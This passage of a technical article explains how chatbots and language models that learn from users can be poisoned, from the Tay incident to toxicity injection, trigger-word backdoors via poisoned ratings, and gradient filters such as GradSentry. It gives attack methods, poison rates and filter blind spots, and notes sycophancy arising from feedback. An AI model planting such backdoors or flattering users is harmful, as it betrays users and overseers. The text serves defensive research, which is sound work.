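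Ottenheimer dismisses the reply as illogical, which is true but doesn't explain where it came from. Thomas offers a more useful explanation, that the sentence looks like something a program would build by linking words that often occur together, such as Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism. The same pattern could have produced a sentence about Gervais learning religion from Jesus, the inventor of Christianity, but few people would have taken a screenshot of it.

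When another user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. This looks more like something learned from a bigot, but a bot that picks replies by matching patterns could give the same answer about almost any event, and in most conversations the words would be harmless. A third tweet, which mocked Caitlyn Jenner for being transgender, is harder to explain as an accident of matching. But the original public data may have contained many similar remarks, and Microsoft never said how it had cleaned that data.

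Another possible source is Tay's adaptation of its speech to each person. A user who had been abusive for an hour might have received abuse in return while everyone else got ordinary replies. That would resemble the memory poisoning described at the start, except that it would affect only the attacker.

A few offensive replies among 96,000 tweets would be unsurprising even if nobody had tampered with the bot. If one reply in a thousand was offensive by accident, there would be 96 of them. The true rate is unknown, but people were asking Tay provocative questions all day and sharing the worst answers, which made accidents more likely and more visible.

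Two kinds of evidence would make the case that Tay was poisoned much stronger, but neither has been found. The first is a distinctive phrase, absent from Tay's original data, that one user planted and the bot later used with a different user. The second is a record of steadily worsening answers to a fixed set of harmless questions asked every hour.

Thomas quotes a comment on the forum Hacker News from a developer who had better evidence about another bot. That bot became casually racist a day or two after it went live, and the developer used logs to trace the change to one particularly vitriolic person. The bot improved over the following months but still occasionally made a racist remark. So users can corrupt a bot this way, and researchers have since studied the process in controlled experiments on chatbots that learn from their users. Tay's most notorious tweets were probably echoes,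 and it is still unclear whether any of the others came from poisoned data.

### What would have prevented it

If MITRE is right, Microsoft failed to control how conversations became training data. It should have checked users' messages before Tay could learn from or search them, limited how much any one account could add, and kept a clean copy of the bot to restore. Removing the command after the attack would not have been enough, because the abusive text would still have been in the data.

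If Thomas and Ottenheimer are right, the work on the data would have made no difference to the worst tweets. Thomas blames poor quality control, meaning that nobody checked which commands the finished bot still obeyed. A tester with a list of those commands would have found the problem in minutes by trying each one with hostile text. Microsoft also had a recent warning that a bot can embarrass its owner by repeating what strangers write, even if it learns nothing from them. Ingram recalls that in 2015 Gawker Media got a Coca-Cola bot, built to retweet messages from fans, to post passages from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*.

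Some remedies work against only one kind of offensive tweet:

| Where the tweet came from | Remove the command before launch | Vet users' messages before reuse | Block listed words in every outgoing tweet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user dictated it | Prevents it | No effect | Catches it if it contains a listed word |
| Tay reused another user's message | Prevents it only if the message got in through the command | Prevents it if the check recognises the abuse | Catches it if it contains a listed word |
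| It came from the original public data | No effect | No effect | Catches it if it contains a listed word |
| Tay combined harmless phrases by accident | No effect | No effect | Often misses it |

Word lists are crude, but they would have helped. WGBH notes that developers usually stop chatbots from repeating words such as "Hitler" and "genocide", and blocking "Hitler" would have stopped the Gervais reply. It would have missed the answer about the Holocaust, which is offensive only because of the question. Microsoft did have some filters for vulgarity, according to BuzzFeed News's sources at the company. Any such filter has to check the final text just before the bot posts it, because a command that copies the user's words will bypass a filter that checks only the replies the bot composes.

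In Business Insider, the technology analyst Azeem Azhar suggested the simpler precaution of having people approve Tay's tweets for the first few days, even if that slowed the replies. At 100 tweets a minute and five seconds per tweet, this would have required about nine reviewers at a time. They would have needed to read the user's message as well as the reply, which takes longer, but they could then have caught the answer about the Holocaust. They would also have quickly noticed how many messages began with "repeat after me".

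## Updating a deployed model on what its users say

Microsoft advertised Tay as a chatbot that would get smarter as people talked to it, and developers still find the idea attractive. Conversations cost little to collect, cover what people ask about, and keep a model up to date. But training on them also lets every user add to the training data. How much an attacker can do depends on whether the company uses the user's own words, the user's ratings of the answers, or only the questions, which paid staff then answer.

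### Dialog-based learning

In dialog-based learning, a company periodically retrains a deployed chatbot on its recent conversations with users. *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023) describes the cycle. The company saves the bot's conversations, and software cuts each one into pairs of a context (say, the last three messages) and the response that came next. A filter may remove poor responses. The company then fine-tunes the bot on the remaining pairs, releases the new version and starts collecting conversations again.

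Fine-tuning on a pair, made up of a context and a response, makes the bot more likely to give that response in that context. The software uses only responses that users wrote, because a bot that trained on its own messages would reinforce its own mistakes. So if the bot says it is 45 degrees outside and a user replies with an insult, the remark becomes the context and the insult the response. After the next update, someone else who mentions the weather may get the insult.

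An attacker who poisons an ordinary fine-tuning set can write both the question and the answer. When a company updates a deployed bot on what its users say, an attacker can write only their own messages, not the bot's or other users', and has no say in how the company trains. These limits matter less than they seem to, because the bot learns to imitate the attacker's side of the conversation. The attacker's earlier messages also become part of the context for later ones.

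### A controlled version of the attack

Weeks and colleagues tested this on two small chatbots. They built one by fine-tuning BART, a language model with 140 million parameters, on about 13,000 conversations from English-learning websites. The other was a compressed version of BlenderBot, a 400-million-parameter chatbot that Facebook had trained on conversations chosen for traits such as empathy and knowledge.

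Using real people would have been expensive and ethically questionable, so the researchers had other chatbots play the ordinary users and automated agents play the malicious ones. For each bot, they generated 24,000 ten-message conversations. The simulated users wrote half of the messages, which gave 120,000 training pairs. The researchers then trained five copies of each bot, each on a random half of the pairs.

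The injection rate is the share of conversations that contain at least one toxic message. In the indiscriminate attack, the agent was abusive at every turn it had in the affected conversations. In the backdoor attack, it first wrote a polite message containing a trigger word and then answered the bot's reply with abuse, so that the trigger was in the context of the abuse. A separate classifier judged the retrained bots' replies. The percentages of toxic replies were:

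| Chatbot and attack | Message to the bot | No attack | 1% of conversations | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, indiscriminate | Polite | 0 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 22.0 |
| BART, indiscriminate | Abusive | 0.6 | 9.6 | 37.8 | 60.5 |
| BlenderBot, indiscriminate | Polite | 0.04 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| BlenderBot, indiscriminate | Abusive | 0.6 | 4.6 | 24.4 | 40.1 |
| BART, backdoor | Polite, with trigger | – | 0.1 | 74.8 | 89.6 |
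| BlenderBot, backdoor, varied abuse | Polite, with trigger | – | 0.3 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| BlenderBot, backdoor, repetitive abuse | Polite, with trigger | – | 7.4 | 70.6 | 99.5 |

The damage shows first in replies to abusive messages. When 1 percent of conversations were attacked, the BART bot almost never gave toxic replies to polite messages, but it gave them to nearly a tenth of abusive ones. A company that tested the new version only on polite messages would have missed the problem.

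Weeks and colleagues suspect that BlenderBot resisted better because its training conversations were carefully chosen. They may be right, but the two bots also differed in size and training settings, and BlenderBot's resistance disappeared when the backdoor attack used more repetitive abuse. Defenders can spot more repetitive abuse more easily, so removing near-duplicates before training is worthwhile.

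These injection rates are high for a popular service. If a bot has 10 million conversations between updates, an attacker would need 100,000 of them to reach 1 percent. For a small company's bot with 1,000 conversations a month, 100 would make up 10 percent. Weeks and colleagues cite Tay as a real case of this attack, but their experiment can't show that it was. They used a bot that they knew would retrain on its users' words, and whether Tay did so is disputed.

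Filters worked well against an attacker who didn't try to evade them. Removing toxic pairs before training cut the BART bot's toxic replies at the 30 percent injection rate from 22.0 percent to zero for polite messages and from 60.5 to 5.9 percent for abusive ones. This overstates the filter's performance, because the same classifier had picked the toxic comments used to train the attacking agent and also graded the bot's replies. Perspective API, a public moderation service, caught only 17.3 percent of the poison at its recommended threshold, and the researchers had to lower the threshold to make it useful. A filter trained only on insults caught 70 percent of the poison aimed at the BART bot, while one trained on several kinds of abuse caught 97 percent. All the filters did worse against an attacker who adapted to them. Even the best defence against such an attacker, which also screened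 the bot's replies, left the BART bot giving toxic answers to 18 percent of abusive messages.

### Poisoning through ratings

If a company collects only users' ratings of its model's answers, it can avoid teaching the model to imitate users. An attacker can still choose the prompts and the ratings, but the model writes every answer.

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied an attacker among the people hired to compare a model's answers. The attacker writes harmful requests that include a secret trigger word and marks the more harmful of two answers as the safer one. The attacker hopes that adding the trigger to any harmful request will make the finished model comply, even with kinds of requests the attacker never wrote.

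The researchers simulated this on a public dataset of about 42,500 comparisons. The poison first affects the reward model, which learns to predict people's preferences. When 212 of the comparisons (0.5 percent) were poisoned, a reward model with 7 billion parameters picked the safer answer 42.5 percent of the time with the trigger present, which is worse than chance. Without the trigger it scored 74.5 percent, about the same as a clean reward model, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the attack.

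Corrupting the language model itself was harder. In the next stage, the reward model, instead of a person, rates the language model's new answers. The backdoor survived this stage only when about 5 percent of the comparisons (roughly 2,100) were poisoned, although 3 percent was enough for a backdoor limited to one topic. Rando and Tramèr think the method tolerates some poison because it already has to tolerate honest disagreement between raters. They say that poisoning 5 percent may be impractical for a real attacker, and their experiments already favored the attacker by assuming that nobody checked the ratings and that both stages used the same prompts.

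In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker even less access. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only write prompts and vote answers up or down. The user writes a prompt that makes the model about equally likely to give a true answer or a chosen false one, then votes for the false one. The balance matters because a user can't reward an answer that never appears, and the model learns little from a vote for an answer it already gives every time.

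The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 examples of simulated feedback, 200 of them poisoned, using a method that learns directly from single votes without a reward model. The poisoned examples promoted the false claim that a made-up animal called a wag exists. The model chose this claim in 5 percent of multiple-choice tests before the attack and in up to 65 percent afterwards. Its score on a general knowledge benchmark barely changed.

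Multiple-choice questions make the attack look stronger than it is. When the researchers asked the model what a wag was without offering choices, it went back to its old answer, even in larger runs with up to 40 percent poison. It gave false answers 16 percent of the time only when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned. Training on pairs of answers also weakened the attack, reducing its effect on the multiple-choice questions to 11 percent. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the main result, which is generous. Their most worrying finding is that, with the original 200 poisoned examples, the model wrote code that skipped a standard security check in 60 percent of open-ended tasks. They suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to make it believe in a new animal.

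The two studies give conflicting evidence on whether the share of poison or the number of poisoned examples matters more. Rando and Tramèr tend to think the share does, because two passes over data with 3 percent poison had less effect than one pass over data with 5 percent, but they never changed the size of the dataset. Hillel and colleagues varied the size in a test with false financial news and found that 100 poisoned examples still worked when mixed with 10,000 clean ones. The model chose the false headline 73 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent before the attack. They suspect that clean feedback on other subjects has gradients roughly at right angles to those of the poison. By the one-step rule, such feedback would neither help nor undo the attack.

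Their result fits Souly's finding about pre-training and is the safer one to use for planning. However, 100 votes isn't a general threshold, because overriding a model's safety training is a much bigger change than shifting its choice between two headlines.

Feedback can also make a model worse when nobody is attacking it. Hillel and colleagues describe sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its users, as a known risk of learning from what users like, and cite OpenAI's 2025 disclosure about it.

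### Telling helpers from trolls

All of these attacks depend on the company trusting every contributor equally. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta looked for ways to avoid this. They trained a small classifier to separate safe messages from unsafe ones, using labels from simulated users with about ten messages each. Half of the data came from helpers, who labelled everything correctly, and half from trolls, who gave the wrong label 80 percent of the time.

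When the classifier was trained on all the examples, it made errors on 31 percent of a clean test set, compared with 4 percent when all the users were helpers. When the researchers removed exactly the bad examples, which is possible only in a simulation, the error rate was 8 percent. The goal for a practical method was to get as close to 8 percent as possible.

Their methods start by splitting the data into parts. For each part, they train a model on all the others and compare its predictions with the users' labels. Removing every example where the two disagreed cut the error rate to 19 percent. Removing all the data from users with too many disagreements did less well, at 23 percent, partly because trolls also supply some good labels. Combining the two methods worked best, with an error rate of 12 percent. The combination dropped the worst users entirely and removed only the suspicious examples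 from everyone else.

A gentler version gives each example a score:

score(x) = α f(x) + (1 − α) g(x)

Here f(x) is the probability that the checking model assigns to the user's label, g(x) is the average of f over the same user's other examples, and α sets the balance between them. Suppose α is 0.5 and a doubtful label has an f of 0.6. The label scores 0.75 if it comes from a user whose other labels average 0.9, and 0.4 if it comes from a user whose other labels average 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.5, the company would keep it from the first user and drop it from the second.

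These methods also throw away a lot of good data. The best one caught 83 percent of the troll examples, but 46 percent of what it removed was harmless. None of the methods helped against "gaslight trolls", who submit only subtly unsafe messages and label them all safe. Against these trolls, the best method raised the error rate from 21 to 28 percent, perhaps because the data contained no correctly labelled messages of the same kind. A false claim on an obscure subject could cause the same difficulty, since honest users may never have mentioned the subject.

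The simulation used only 200 training messages per run, and few services get half of their data from trolls. But the researchers also examined conversations from the public release of BlenderBot 3. Paid reviewers judged 31 percent of the human messages to be poor, and 42 percent of those to be rude or inappropriate, or about 13 percent of all human messages. Scoring each message alongside the user's other messages again identified the bad ones more accurately than scoring each one alone. Weeks and colleagues left individual users out of their experiments, so nobody has yet tested this defence against their attack.

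### What today's assistants disclose

Training on users' conversations is now normal. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI among the tools that collect conversations to improve their responses.

OpenAI may train on personal ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. If a user who has opted out gives an answer a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. By default, it does not train on data from business accounts or its API.

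Anthropic asks consumers to choose whether it may train models on their conversations. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until October 8, 2025 to decide, and said that if they agreed, the company would keep their conversations for five years. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may also train on conversations that users have rated, after separating them from the user's ID.

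Google trains on Gemini conversations while the Keep Activity setting is on, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. If a user sends feedback with the setting off, Google can use the feedback and the last 24 hours of that user's chats. Human reviewers also read some conversations, judge the answers and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. When a reviewer writes the answer, an attacker can choose the question but not the answer the model learns. Google then has to trust its reviewers, as it would any other contractor who writes fine-tuning data.

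These are privacy notices, and opting out protects the user's privacy but not the model, because an attacker will leave data sharing on. Some privacy measures make a defender's job harder. Once a company has separated ratings from user IDs, it can't tell whether 100 similar votes came from 100 people or from one. It could avoid this by counting and scoring each user's contributions before it removes the ID, or by replacing the ID with a random code that stays the same for each user.

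### Safeguards for each update

A company that trains a model on its users' conversations can add protection at several points between a conversation and the new model's release. The first is a delay between collecting the data and training on it, which gives the company time to investigate complaints, close abusive accounts and remove what they contributed. Delay works well on Wikipedia because other editors can see a bad edit and undo it. Other users can't see a private chat, so waiting a month achieves little unless the company uses that time to look for abuse.

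The next safeguard is a limit on how much any one account can contribute. With a limit of five rated answers per account, the 100 poisoned examples in the financial-news test would take 20 accounts, and the 2,100 or so in Rando and Tramèr's attack would take about 420. If the company keeps old feedback and adds to it every month, the limit has to cover all of an account's answers that are still in the dataset. Otherwise one person could supply all 100 examples from a single account in 20 months. A limit does little if accounts are free and easy to create in bulk.

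Trust weighting deals with some of what gets past the limit. The company can give new accounts little weight and raise that weight as they build up a record of sensible contributions, using a score like that of Ju and colleagues. It should have people read a sample of what the score rejects, because a user who often disagrees with the model may be a troll, an expert correcting it, or someone who speaks a dialect it handles badly.

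Before each release, the company should test the new version on a fixed set of prompts that users can't influence and that it never trains on. General benchmarks are a poor choice, since scores on them barely changed in Hillel's experiments. The set should include abusive messages, where the toxicity in Weeks's experiments appeared first, and open-ended coding tasks, where the votes had the most effect. It should also include questions about subjects that have suddenly become common in the feedback, though even then it may miss a backdoor.

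The company should compare the new version with the original release as well as with last month's version (a later section explains how to measure the difference). If it checks only against the previous month and accepts any update that adds less than half a percentage point of toxic replies, twelve monthly updates could add almost six points and still pass every check. Ju and colleagues did not study whether errors grow or correct themselves over repeated updates.

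If poison gets through anyway, the company can roll back to an earlier model, so it needs to keep every version and a record of the data that went into each update. Restoring last month's model stops the harm at once, but if the poisoned conversations stay in the dataset, the next update will teach the model the same thing again. The company may also have to go back further if each update starts from the previous one. For example, if the poison entered in March and the company discovers it in July, it has to return to the February model and repeat the later updates without the bad data. Training every update from the same clean base model costs more each month, but then the company only has to remove the bad examples and train once.

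## Screening training examples by their gradients

Suppose a company has collected 5,000 fine-tuning examples from sources it only partly trusts. It doesn't know whether anyone has poisoned them or what an attacker would want. It can read the examples, or have another model read them, but subtly bad medical advice and plain lists of numbers have both changed models in ways a reader would not have predicted. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data can pass a safety screen similar to Anthropic's own and still make a small model misaligned.

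An example's gradient contains information that its text doesn't, but the one-step rule can use it only to test for a behaviour the defender already has in mind. If the defender has no specific behaviour in mind, a filter has to look for anomalies in the gradients themselves. The gradients of poisoned examples might resemble one another more than those of clean examples do, or each might have an unusual shape.

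### From activations to gradients

The first filters of this kind were for image classifiers. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, began by training a network on the suspect data. For each label, they recorded the network's activations (the numbers that one of its later layers produces) for every image with that label, and found the direction in which those activations varied most. They then gave each image a score:

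score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

Here R(x) is the list of activations for image x, R̄ is the average for the label, and v is the direction of greatest variation. The images with the highest scores were removed, and a new network was trained on the rest.

This works because a backdoor gives the network a reason to treat the trigger as strong evidence for the label, which pushes the poisoned images away from the clean ones. If poison makes up a share ε of a label's images, and its average lies a distance D from the clean average, the gap adds ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance along the line between the two averages. When D is large enough, that line is close to the direction of greatest variation, and the poisoned images lie far out along it. Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates the groups almost completely if

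D² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is the most that either group varies in any direction. At a poison rate of 5 percent, D has to be about 11 times σ. At 1 percent it has to be about 24 times σ, so rarer poison must stand out more. (A smaller gap may be enough in practice, but the proof doesn't cover it.)

The tests used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. Adding 250 mislabelled pictures that carried a small mark, the trigger, was usually enough to plant a backdoor. In many runs the filter removed all 250. In the worst of the main results it missed 57, yet the trigger worked on the retrained network only 2.0 percent of the time, compared with 1.2 percent for a network trained without poisoned pictures.

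The filter discards many clean images, though. The defender has to guess how many images the attacker poisoned, and the method removes one and a half times that number from every label. With ten labels and a correct guess of 250, it discards 3,750 images to catch 250. The filter also depends on what the network has learned, since the same calculation on raw pixels couldn't find the poison. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an image attack and reports that spectral signatures found none of the poisoned images in most of the cases tested.

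Activation clustering, which Bryant Chen and colleagues published in 2019, also starts from a network's activations but groups them to find the outliers (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, *GradSentry*, 2026). Both methods suit classifiers, where each example has one of a few labels. Researchers still adapt them to newer systems. For example, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) revisits the 2018 method for models that process computer code.

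A chatbot's training examples have no such labels, because the answers are free text. The company would also have to fine-tune the model on the suspect data, filter the data, and then fine-tune again. Filters can remove clean data too. CUBE, a 2022 filter that clusters activations from text models, usually catches all the poison, but on one set of 5,000 trivia questions, 500 of them poisoned, it flagged at least 2,000 examples, including about a third of the clean ones.

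A company can screen examples by their gradients without first training a model on the suspect data, because it can compute the gradients with the model it is about to fine-tune.

### GraCeFul: clustering the gradients

Wu, Cheng and colleagues built a filter called GraCeFul on this idea (*Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, 2024). It processes a dataset in five steps.

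1. It feeds the model one example at a time and computes the gradient for the output layer only. This layer turns the model's internal state into a score for every possible next token. In Llama-2-7B, the 2023 model used in most of the tests, its gradient is a table with 32,000 rows (one per token) and 4,096 columns, or about 131 million numbers.
2. It applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the table as a mixture of waves, from slow to fast. JPEG compression does the same to small blocks of a photograph. GraCeFul keeps the slowest eighth in each direction, which leaves one number in 64, or about 2 million.
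3. It compresses these to 32 numbers per example with principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations that vary most across the dataset.
4. It sorts the examples into two clusters according to the angles between their lists of 32 numbers.
5. It discards the smaller cluster.

The second step relies on a backdoor being a simple rule, in which many different prompts lead to the same planted output, whereas clean questions each have their own answer. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that models learn such simple rules first, and that the difference shows up in the slow waves. The meaning of a slow wave is less clear in this table, because neighbouring rows belong to tokens with neighbouring ID numbers, which may have nothing in common, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually belong to the same object. Wu and colleagues show that the transformed gradients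 separate poisoned from clean examples well, but they compare them with activations, not with untransformed gradients.

Tests of the GraCeFul filter used four sets of questions and answers, WebQA, FreebaseQA, NQ and CoQA, with 10 percent of each set poisoned. The triggers were rare tokens, a fixed sentence, or words placed in two parts of the prompt. Each poisoned answer was the correct answer followed by an invitation to click on a malicious link. Without a filter, the attacks succeeded between 82 and 99 percent of the time. With GraCeFul, none succeeded, and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed within about two and a half percentage points of the unfiltered model's.

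Screening worked about as well with gradients from the last attention layer as with those from the output layer, but when it used gradients from the first layer, the attacks still succeeded 60 to 99 percent of the time.

The last two steps assume that some of the data is poisoned, but less than half, which a company can't check in advance. The filter always splits the data into two clusters and discards the smaller one, even if nobody has poisoned the data. When Zhao and colleagues ran it on clean data, it discarded 4 percent of FreebaseQA but almost half of WebQA. If more than half of the data is poisoned, the smaller cluster is the clean one.

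### GradSentry: scoring one example at a time

GradSentry, from the same university group, scores each example by its own gradient instead of using clusters. The score therefore doesn't depend on the rest of the dataset.

Like GraCeFul, GradSentry computes the gradient of the output layer for one example and keeps an eighth of the rows and an eighth of the columns. GraCeFul applies a cosine transform first, so it keeps a blurred version of the whole gradient. GradSentry skips that step and keeps one corner at full detail, which covers only the first 4,000 or so tokens in the vocabulary. Zhao and colleagues make this cut to save computing time and don't discuss what it leaves out.

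The next step is a singular value decomposition, which breaks any table of numbers into a sum of simple patterns, each of which is one column multiplied by one row. The patterns are ordered by strength, and their strengths are the singular values, written σ₁, σ₂ and so on. GradSentry computes the 16 largest, which account for nearly all of the gradient in the examples that Zhao and colleagues checked.

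It then divides each singular value by their sum, so that the results add up to 1 like probabilities, and measures how evenly they are spread:

p_j = σ_j / (σ₁ + … + σ₁₆)

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₁₆ ln p₁₆)

spectral entropy = H / ln 16

Dividing H by ln 16, its largest possible value, gives a score between 0 and 1. The score is near 0 when one pattern dominates the gradient and 1 when all 16 are equally strong.

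In a simplified example with four singular values, the divisor is ln 4, or 1.386. If the values are 10, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, their shares of the total are 0.833, 0.083, 0.042 and 0.042. Then H is 0.152 + 0.207 + 0.132 + 0.132, or about 0.62, and the spectral entropy is 0.62 / 1.386, or about 0.45. If the values are 4, 3, 3 and 2, the shares are 0.333, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.167, H is about 1.36, and the spectral entropy is about 0.98. GradSentry would treat the second example as the suspicious one. Doubling every singular value would not change the score, because the shares would stay the same.

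To choose a threshold, GradSentry draws a smoothed histogram by placing a small bell curve at each example's score and adding the curves together. For 5,000 examples whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard formula makes each bell about 0.04 wide. If the histogram has one peak at low scores and another at high scores, the threshold is the lowest point between them, and the filter discards every example that scores above it. If there aren't two clear peaks, the threshold is 0.7.

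That fallback is likely to matter when poison is rare, because 50 poisoned examples in 5,000 make a very small peak. But 0.7 doesn't suit every model. Zhao and colleagues used their knowledge of which examples were poisoned to work out the best threshold for several models. It was around 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral but often around 0.80 for Vicuna and Pythia. Using 0.7 for those two would probably flag more clean examples.

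### How well the filters did

Zhao and colleagues used the same four datasets and the same planted ending as the GraCeFul study. They added a fourth attack, triggered by a biblical style of writing instead of a particular word. Llama-2-7B was again the main model, and the poison rate was 10 percent. The table gives the range over the four attacks. F1 is twice the product of recall and precision, divided by their sum.

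| Dataset | CUBE recall | CUBE F1 | GraCeFul recall | GraCeFul F1 | GradSentry recall | GradSentry F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100% | 49–53% | 89–90% | 94–95% | 100% | 70–73% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | 37–40% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8–99.9% |
| CoQA | 98–100% | 31–50% | 99–100% | 99.5–100% | 100% | 99.6–99.7% |
| NQ | 100% | 35–71% | 98–99.6% | 99–99.8% | 100% | 97–98% |

GradSentry caught every poisoned example in all 16 tests, and none of the attacks succeeded after filtering. It flagged very little clean data on three of the datasets, but on WebQA, where 340 of the 3,401 training examples were poisoned, it discarded roughly 250 to 300 clean examples, or 8 to 10 percent of the clean data. GraCeFul, the other gradient filter, flagged no clean examples on WebQA but missed 35 to 39 poisoned ones.

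In Zhao and colleagues' own results, the attacks on WebQA had a success rate of zero even though GraCeFul left more than 30 poisoned examples in the data. This doesn't support their argument that finding all the poison matters more because even a few remaining examples might preserve the backdoor. Their worry is still sensible, since a different attack might need fewer examples, so the result doesn't show that it is safe to leave some in.

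The accuracy figures are less useful for choosing between the filters. GradSentry had the best accuracy on ordinary questions in 8 of the 16 tests, but training results vary by chance. GraCeFul removed exactly the poisoned examples from FreebaseQA in all four tests, yet the model's accuracy afterwards was 54.6 percent in one test and between 62 and 63 percent in the others. Few of the differences between GradSentry and GraCeFul are that large.

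GradSentry's recall stayed at 100 percent at every poison rate from 1 to 90 percent. Above 50 percent, its average F1 was 98.8 percent, while those of CUBE and GraCeFul fell to 50 percent or less. At rates of 5 percent and below, GradSentry's average F1 was 82.4 percent, because precision falls as poison becomes rarer (a later section covers this problem at realistic rates). On data with no poison, it kept 97.2 percent of the examples on average, compared with 79.4 percent for GraCeFul and 73.4 percent for CUBE. WebQA was again the hardest dataset, and GradSentry discarded 10.6 percent of it.

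Poisoned examples also had higher scores in six other models of about 6 to 9 billion parameters, though only on FreebaseQA. The paper also reports results for full fine-tuning, which changes all of the model's weights. Most of the other tests used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights and takes less compute. The filter runs before training starts, so its recall and F1 figures are identical for both methods. The full fine-tuning results confirm that the filtered data is safe to use with either method, but they aren't separate evidence that the filter can find poison.

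GradSentry also caught every poisoned example from an attack Zhao and colleagues designed to evade it, though they say stronger attacks remain to be tested.

### Why poisoned examples score high

Zhao and colleagues explain that poisoned examples score high because the model has to learn both the normal answer and the link between the trigger and the planted output, which spreads the gradient over more directions than a clean example would. Clean examples mostly reinforce what the model already knows, so their gradients lie along a few established directions.

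This is plausible, but the tests don't show that it is right. They don't rule out a simpler explanation, which is that the poisoned answers are longer. For one answer, the gradient of the output layer is a sum with one term per token:

G = Σ (p_t − e_t) h_tᵀ

Here p_t is the model's list of probabilities for token t, e_t is a list with a 1 for the correct token and 0 for all the others, and h_t is the model's internal state just before that token. Each term is one column multiplied by one row, so it is a single pattern. A sum of T such terms can't have more than T non-zero singular values. If the loss counts only the tokens of the answer, as is usual in fine-tuning, the highest score that a short answer can get is therefore

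ln T / ln 16

That comes to 0 for one token, 0.25 for two, 0.5 for four and 0.75 for eight. Only answers of 16 tokens or more can reach 1.

The best thresholds on FreebaseQA were between 0.755 and 0.758, so any clean answer of up to eight tokens had to score below them. Many answers to trivia questions are that short. Every poisoned answer was a normal answer plus the same ending, which adds at least seven tokens, and more if the software splits the web address. Much of the gap between clean and poisoned scores could therefore come from length alone. But length only limits how high a score can go, so this doesn't prove that shorter poisoned answers would have scored low.

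Several other results fit an explanation based on the ending. The four triggers are very different, yet GradSentry's F1 on FreebaseQA varied by only a tenth of a percentage point between them, as one would expect if the score depends mainly on the answer. Zhao and colleagues themselves write that the planted ending dominates the gradient's structure. The filter also works best near the model's output. With the automatic threshold, gradients from the output layer gave an F1 of 99.8 percent, while the best result from the feed-forward parts of a middle layer was 18.2 percent. That is exactly the F1 of a filter that flags everything when 10 percent of the data is poisoned. (With the best possible threshold it would have been 95.4 percent, so the middle layer did contain a signal, but the automatic method couldn't find the valley.)

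GradSentry keeps only a corner of the gradient, which may add to the effect, though nobody has tested this. For each token, the largest entry in the gradient is usually in the row of the correct token. If that row is outside the corner, the filter loses most of the token's contribution. Many tokenisers give common words low ID numbers, which makes their rows more likely to fall inside the corner. The planted ending consists mostly of common words, while the clean answers are often names, so the filter may have kept more of the ending's gradient.

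Zhao and colleagues do not report a control that would show how much of the result is due to the poison. They could add a harmless ending of the same length, such as an invitation to see the help page, to 10 percent of the clean answers and score those examples too. If these also scored above the threshold, GradSentry would be detecting added text of any kind.

### Where the filters may fail

Each research team gave all its poisoned examples the same planted output. This especially helps GraCeFul, because examples with the same output have similar gradients and form a tight cluster. If an attacker's examples each had a different answer, they might not form a cluster, and the filter could divide the data by subject or language instead and discard the smaller group. GradSentry should handle varied answers better because it doesn't compare examples with one another. But it would still catch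 a poisoned example only if its gradient were unusually even, and there is no obvious reason why a wrong answer about as long as the right one should have such a gradient. The reported perfect recall is therefore little evidence of recall on poison that gives, for example, the wrong capital of Peru.

Poison without a trigger is harder to detect by gradients. The bad medical advice and insecure code that caused emergent misalignment contained no trigger to link to an output, so the double-task explanation gives no reason to expect high scores. If every example in the set is bad, there are also no clean ones to compare them with. Methods that start from a known bad behaviour, covered in the next section, suit this kind of poison better.

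Unusual clean data can cause the opposite mistake. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training*, used gradients to study what good training data looks like, and found that its gradients are more evenly spread than those of poor data. They measured this spread by effective rank, which is e raised to the power H, or the number of equally strong directions that would give the same entropy. The two worked examples above have effective ranks of about 1.9 and 3.9.

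Li and colleagues used a separate model to score a set of instructions and answers for quality. In one part of the attention layers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the gradients from the best 200 examples had an average effective rank of 167, compared with 41 for the worst 200. Difficult maths problems with long worked solutions reached 510, compared with 263 for easier ones. Better examples also had higher effective ranks under three other measures of quality and in several families of models.

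Filtering out high-entropy examples might therefore remove some of the best data. The two studies aren't directly comparable, since Li and colleagues looked at attention layers and used all the singular values, while GradSentry uses 16 from the output layer. Text length may also explain part of Li's result, because the gradient of a 100-token text can't have an effective rank of 510. The results for trivia questions may not apply to a company whose examples contain step-by-step solutions.

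Mixed datasets have a related problem. If a company combines 4,000 short answers with 1,000 long explanations, the scores may form two peaks even though nobody has poisoned the data. GradSentry would put its threshold in the valley between the peaks and discard most of the explanations. Because the method only finds a gap between two groups, a person has to look at examples from each group to see how they differ.

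### Using the filters on a real dataset

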